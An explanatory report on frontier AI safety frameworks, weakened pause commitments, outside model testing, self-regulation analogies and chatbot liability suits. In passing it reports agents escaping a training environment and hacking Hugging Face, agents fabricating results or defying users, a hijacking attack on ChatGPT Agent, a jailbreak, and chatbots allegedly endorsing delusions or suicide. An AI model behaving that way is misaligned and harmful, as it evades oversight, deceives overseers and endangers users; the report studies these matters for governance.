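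Google DeepMind organises its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. The April 2026 version added another type of capability level and a stricter security standard. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, considers it an improvement but finds that the new section on governance is thin and that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, a designated internal body must approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed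 an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

At all three companies, insiders make the ordinary release decision. Anthropic comes closest to having an outside veto, through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can approve it themselves.

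Every company can also change its framework. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind has issued four. Many of the changes are harmless or useful. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report. But a company can lower a requirement just before that requirement would apply.

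On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard a model must meet once it crosses certain thresholds. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers Anthropic had to guard against, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level comes from many people using a jailbroken model, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model add little to it. That may well be right, but Anthropic judged its own argument when meeting the older standard would have been expensive.

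### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's framework has had its most serious test so far in cybersecurity. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

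OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra's release. In the meantime, OpenAI gave vetted security teams GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its older model Sol with fewer restrictions on security work, so they could prepare for autonomous attacks.

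OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after reaching its conclusion. By then the company no longer doubted the rating, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI justified the release by saying it had significantly strengthened its safeguards against the model taking harmful actions in cyberspace. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists some of the restrictions, including stricter isolation of the model and encryption of its checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model that could be stolen. OpenAI also limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, with plans to give defenders wider access later.

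This argument rests on two claims, that the model is at the Critical level and that the safeguards are good enough for that level. Outsiders have tested the first claim fairly well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with Sol on tasks that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
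| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly much better than Sol, but it failed every Elite task, which left some doubt about how it would do against the best-protected targets.

The UK's AI Security Institute reduced that doubt in December. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute designed with a security review and without planting any way in, so a model had to find its own. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, compromised the network in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and that Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in compute, according to Thesis9's *Can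 GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

A real company might have stopped some of these attacks, because the network had no security team watching it and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, the institute said in its blog post on the test that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. Sol's failures suggest that the head start does not fully explain the results.

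The second part of OpenAI's argument is much less certain. The institute rightly switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure ability, so the test can't show how well those safeguards work. They are what prevents the public from using a model that can break into a hardened network for $50. The jailbreak of Fable 5 in June is a reason for caution, since long testing before launch had missed it. A similar jailbreak of Astra could have worse consequences.

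### The changed promises to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In October 2024, Anthropic still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It now sets out the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

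Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most clearly from its own plans at the higher threshold for biological weapons. It recommends that developers secure their models against well-resourced attackers, roughly at the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting biological threats. It has also moved many of its plans for stronger safeguards into a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", whose aims it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

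Neither of the older versions was absolute. The 2023 policy had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly, and the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without comparable ones. The 2026 rewrite gave competitors a much larger role. An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations, and two of them involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research:

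- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.
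- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic and another careful company are about level with a reckless third. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in this situation, because it isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor has contained the risk. This looks like the most probable situation in a close race, and also one in which a pause would have the greatest drawbacks. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so, as any company is with or without a policy.

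OpenAI has also made its promises depend on competitors. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Version 2 lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

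Google DeepMind makes a similar point about theft. According to ConductAtlas, the company acknowledges that its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic's old policy required it to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level no matter what anyone else did. It now argues that keeping such a promise could leave the world less safe, but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

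Critics answer that any developer can make the same argument. If Anthropic won't stop because OpenAI might continue, and OpenAI won't stop because Anthropic might, both will keep building models they consider too dangerous. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it binds a company when pausing would hurt its business, and a company that drops the promise before it has to pause gives its rivals less reason to be careful. The change also fits badly with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for what competitors do. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, makes this criticism more bluntly, mocking Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if nobody at OpenAI could do anything about it.

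Both sides have a point, and much depends on how long the pause would last. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment. Both companies were still among the leaders in December, so a developer can apparently stop alone for some weeks without falling far behind. A pause until somebody solves a hard research problem could well make it lose the lead, and Anthropic's argument is much stronger in that case. That argument doesn't rule out a firm promise to stop for a fixed time, such as two months, but neither company's framework contains one.

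The weaker wording may also have legal consequences, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But Anthropic says it addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the Responsible Scaling Policy alone doesn't show what California could enforce against it.

### Shared limits on capability

Others can continue when one developer pauses alone, so the obvious remedy is for developers to agree on when to stop. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that they agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would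 rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future.

Developers need a common measure for this, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a week earlier that Jakub Pachocki had put the idea forward. To calculate it, a developer gives the model a text of N tokens and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

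loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten tokens. Raising that probability to one in eight would lower its perplexity to 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so developers would limit capability by agreeing on a minimum perplexity. Under Pachocki's plan, each developer would stay above that minimum until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

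Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's record of loss over time, which developers rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he sees serious problems with basing a limit on it.

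One objection is that loss captures only what a model learns in pre-training and not in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they hack a network. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could, for example, leave out training data that helps with the test text but adds little to the abilities the developer wants. Finally, a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, since that could improve their models without bringing them closer to the limit. Compute thresholds in law have a similar weakness.

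These objections apply more to using perplexity alone than to shared limits. Pachocki had suggested combining perplexity with other measurements, and a limit could include tests of hacking or automated research. Such tests measure dangerous capabilities more directly, but they are also harder to define and interpret, as Anthropic's thresholds show.

Agreement on a measure would leave harder questions open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers observed it, or what would happen to any that exceeded it. Without a check, a developer that suspected its rivals of cheating would have the same reason to continue as it has now.

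Amodei wants a legal speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of its research done by AI systems.

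## Do developers keep their promises, and who checks?

Developers mostly keep the promises that are easy to keep or that help sell their models. Outsiders can't tell whether they keep many of the others. Three studies have graded companies' promises and safety practices, but all three rely largely on what the companies disclose. Outside evaluators such as METR see more, but only as much as the developer allows. In the chemical industry, a voluntary programme without inspections failed to reduce pollution faster. Nuclear operators, which faced regular inspections and a strict regulator, probably did better.

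### Three sets of grades

Nine more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Apple, later joined the seven that made commitments at the White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether all 16 had kept their promises. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

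The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024.

The scores for individual commitments are more revealing. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. Some of those zeros may be unfair, because a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but more than half of them did so because they had no models that produce either.

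Wang and colleagues also can't show that the commitments changed anything. A company that was already testing its models before 2023 would have scored well just by continuing. They recommend that signatories of any future commitments publish a report after six months, partly to show which actions the companies took because of the commitments.

Stelling and colleagues graded the text of 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which they based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and none described a proper process for finding dangers it hadn't already listed.

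The benchmark is deliberately demanding and the industry is young, so low scores are partly to be expected. But a company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one developer had already accepted each of those practices, so it is hard to argue that they are all unworkable.

Because the study grades only the text, a company could score well with thresholds far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, from before the company weakened its promise to pause.

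The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Besides promises, the indicators cover matters such as testing, harm to users and whistleblower protection. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts chose how to weight the indicators, so another panel might have graded differently.

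The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and one of its indicators records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This measures agreement with a campaign and has little to do with whether a company keeps its promises. It is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so it probably had little effect on the overall grades. The institute also published the evidence its experts saw, so a sceptical reader can regrade the companies.

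| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study grades | Public evidence that companies kept the White House commitments | The text of safety frameworks | Safety practices, as judged by experts |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | 53% (average) | 18% (median) | D- (median) |
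| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |
| Main weakness | Misses good practice that companies don't publish | Can't tell whether companies follow the text | Depends on the panel, and can't verify companies' claims |

OpenAI scored both 83% and 33% because it published evidence for most of the rather vague promises it made in 2023, while its own framework commits it to fairly little. The rankings differ for similar reasons. Meta ranked just ahead of Google DeepMind for the text of its framework, which is more explicit about how a model could cause harm, but well behind it in the experts' overall grades. All three studies put OpenAI and Anthropic at or near the top, but the studies share many sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

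### Promises that outsiders can check

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check, and companies have broken several. According to Stelling and colleagues, six companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had not done so. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had none when the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026.

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although it had committed to sharing them. A draft of xAI's framework had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed these thresholds from the final version, which it published the following month.

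Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder to check. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how far they had put their own frameworks into practice. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its framework. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", more than two years after publishing its first framework. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is really behind or just more candid. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should help them find out.

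### How an outside test works

Government institutes and private organisations both test unreleased models. The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States. Among the private organisations, METR studies whether models can act independently or automate research, Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio tests models' biological abilities, and Irregular tests their hacking abilities. None of these testers can demand access to a model, so each needs an agreement with the developer.

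The developer and the tester first agree on what to test and what must stay confidential. The developer then provides an early version of the model, usually over a remote connection. Ideally, it also provides a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI has also given the UK institute unpublished details of its safeguards so that the institute can look for weaknesses as a well-informed attacker would. The tester reports its results, and the developer decides what to change and what to publish.

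The Future of Life Institute collected details from companies' documents and from their answers to its survey.

| Model | Some of the outside testers | Longest continuous access | Publication of results from before release | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK institute | Two to three weeks | Needs OpenAI's approval | Finished after wide use by staff |
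| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Google publishes its own summary | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute | Not disclosed | Testers can publish after Anthropic's review | Not disclosed |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Finished before wide use by staff |

Three weeks is a short time for testers to learn how a new model behaves, build tools that let it act on a computer, and then try many ways of bringing out its full abilities. If they find nothing dangerous, they may just have run out of time. OpenAI and Google also limited how many requests testers could send, although the limits were higher than for ordinary customers.

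Outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also came too late to protect anyone from the risks of using the model inside the company, though they could still have influenced the public release. The break-in at Hugging Face a few months later began with models that OpenAI was testing internally.

OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system card, the report it publishes with each major model. Once a model is on sale, testers can run new tests and publish the results without asking OpenAI's permission. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers and says that payment never depends on the result. It also says that METR and the two government institutes have no financial ties to it, though it offers every tester free use of its models.

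These tests also leave the developer's own work largely unexamined. None of the nine companies reported asking independent experts to check whether its internal tests for dangerous abilities were accurate and well designed.

### A security flaw in ChatGPT Agent

Outside testing has improved some products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) describes an example. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them.

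CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, but it gives a specific account and admits that its engineers were wrong. The testers found a problem that OpenAI's staff had missed. However, the repair took only a day, and a developer might respond differently to a finding that required months of work.

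### Testing by permission

A developer can choose its testers, limit what they look at, and stop inviting one whose reports embarrass it. Even if no developer ever does this, a tester that hopes to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They published a 91-page analysis in August. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events happened that week, so the investigators could explain in detail how the agents worked together, but one week of events is much less useful for explaining why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do this.

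METR has since gone further and asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR had already recorded 44 cases in which big developers' agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users didn't want.

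Investigators also depend on staff to tell them what happened and which records exist. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had violated policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be cautious about what they tell an outside investigator.

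Developers can give evaluators a better view by letting them work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after Anthropic pledged to do this, Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations. The programme has rules on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and when the assessors can publish.

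Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at OpenAI's offices. Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. They will report their findings to OpenAI and the public. Reviews that check the developer's tests as well as the model had been missing.

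But many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to start it. An assessor with a fixed subject can judge whether certain tests are good, but is less likely than an employee with wider access to notice a problem nobody had thought to ask about. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the promise, but it had not done so by early December.

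Testing by consent is a reasonable approach. A developer may show a trusted tester its unfinished safeguards and the model's chain of thought, which it would probably resist showing to a hostile inspector. The developer also can't easily replace METR with a more compliant firm, because the public has less reason to believe a firm it has never heard of. But testing by consent doesn't cover developers that refuse to be tested. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

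### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged public trust in chemical companies. The American industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which required all members to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In the early years, the association didn't require outside inspections and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

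King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' plants with those of other chemical companies. They could do this because US law requires plants to report their toxic emissions to a public register. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for plant size and industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and change little.

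*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that plants in the programme had about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than similar plants outside it. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, by the same researchers in the same year, found that the programme reduced accidents by about two-thirds. The results probably differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, they will put more effort into preventing the theft of their models than into preventing harm to strangers.

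Like early Responsible Care, the White House commitments gave careful and careless companies the same good publicity, left most of the details to each company, and had no penalties. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74% in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 41% for the other companies. But these six are among the largest and best-funded AI companies and would probably have scored well anyway, so the gap is weak evidence that membership works. AI has no equivalent of the emissions register, so researchers can't repeat King and Lenox's study to see whether the commitments reduced harm.

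### Inspections in the nuclear industry

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes its methods. INPO normally inspects every plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other plants, and grades what they find. It reveals the grades to the operators' chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run company has to face the others. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

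The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut down reactors, backs up INPO. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed that backing. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

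Reactors became more reliable during the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every US nuclear plant operator joined it and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. The statistical evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution. The case for INPO rests more on how it dealt with plants such as Peach Bottom.

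The AI industry has some of the features that helped INPO. There are only a few frontier developers, they have the expertise to inspect one another, and a disaster at one would hurt them all. The Hugging Face break-in has already led to new safety rules in California, which may affect developers that had nothing to do with it.

But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could share what they learned without losing customers. An AI developer that let its peers inspect an unreleased model would be showing it to its rivals. Independent organisations such as METR are better suited to these inspections, as long as they get enough access.

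The other difference is what happens when a company ignores the inspectors. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, which makes it the nearest equivalent to the NRC. No US agency has a power designed for this. If OpenAI rejects an embedded assessor's recommendations, the assessor can publish its findings under the terms it agreed with OpenAI but can't stop the company from using or selling the model.

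## Do lawsuits and insurers make unsafe AI expensive?

A developer whose product hurts someone may have to pay for the harm, even if no regulator looked at the product. Families have sued Character.AI, OpenAI and Google over chatbots that they say encouraged suicide. Character.AI and Google have settled some of these cases, and Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products while lawsuits were under way. But a family has to prove that the chatbot caused the death, which is hard, and the worst harms from AI could cost more than a developer can pay. Insurers could partly make up for these limits by charging careless companies more, but many have instead sought permission to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

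### Liability and the price of precaution

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. A product liability claim instead requires showing that the product was defective, for example because of a dangerous design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused the harm. Under strict product liability, a careful company can still lose, although many US courts ask whether a safer design was feasible, which overlaps with asking whether the company took reasonable care.

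Economists value liability mainly because it changes what companies do beforehand. Suppose $10 million of precautions would remove a 1% chance of $2 billion in harm. The expected harm falls by

1% × $2 billion = $20 million

so the precautions are worth taking. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take them out of self-interest. No official needs to know that the precautions exist, which is a real advantage when developers know far more about their models than regulators do.

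A developer that can pay only $500 million of a $2 billion claim would escape the rest through bankruptcy. Precautions would then save it just 1% × $500 million, or $5 million, so it may skip them. If the company could pay the full $2 billion but its victims would win only a quarter of the time, its expected bill would again be $5 million. Liability also relies on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that would owe the full $2 billion but wrongly puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% will expect precautions to save it only $2 million, and will skip them too.

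### The Character.AI ruling

Megan Garcia brought the best-known case in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February, and she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. She sued the company, its founders and Google on claims including product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that a chatbot is software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

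In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That is a good objection to a claim that a chatbot flatters its users too much, but a weaker one to a claim about missing age checks, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot writes. Goldman also thinks, however, that the First Amendment prevents courts from requiring age checks.

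Character.AI's other main defence was that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. According to AEI, it cited many cases in which courts had dismissed claims over media that allegedly led to a suicide. Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. Goldman thinks words are obviously speech, whoever or whatever produces them. Even if higher courts agree with him, developers may still be liable. Mondaq notes that courts have declined to treat the First Amendment as a complete bar to claims over missing warnings.

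The ruling also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, the underlying language model. Goldman fears that this could make any developer liable for whatever other companies build on its model. But Conway relied on allegations that Google played a substantial part in integrating its technology into Character.AI, so a developer that only sells access to a model might have a better defence.

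In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms, Dawn reports. An appeal court will therefore probably never review Conway's ruling, which doesn't bind other judges. In earlier litigation over social media, a California judge decided that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead. So a family may have a case even if a court decides that a chatbot is not a product.

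### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The same day, OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards, including easier access to emergency services (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). It introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. The timing suggests that the suits played a part, but both companies were also facing bad publicity and questions from politicians.

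The plaintiffs in seven more suits, filed in November 2025, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly endorsed his delusions. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over the same two deaths, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

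Later claims go beyond conversations about suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Google faces a suit over Gemini on school laptops.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states' cases may be easier to win than the families', because consumer protection law generally lets a state penalise a misleading claim without proving that it caused a particular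 death. As with SB 53, though, a company can reduce this risk by promising less about safety.

### Why cause is hard to prove

A family must normally show that the death would not have happened without the defect. In the Raine case, OpenAI responded that Adam had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Some newer cases seem chosen partly to counter this defence. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, says he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

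Chat logs give these families better evidence than most claimants have, because the logs record everything the product told the user. But they can't show what the user would have done without it, and statistics may not prove this either. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of suicides among its users from 100 a year to 150. It has caused 50 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 150 is only a third. Civil courts usually require proof that the product more likely than not caused the death, so on these figures alone all 150 families would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 50 deaths. Other courts limit which injuries count. Mondaq describes a New York case about online gambling in which the judge dismissed claims of addiction because state law required a physical injury.

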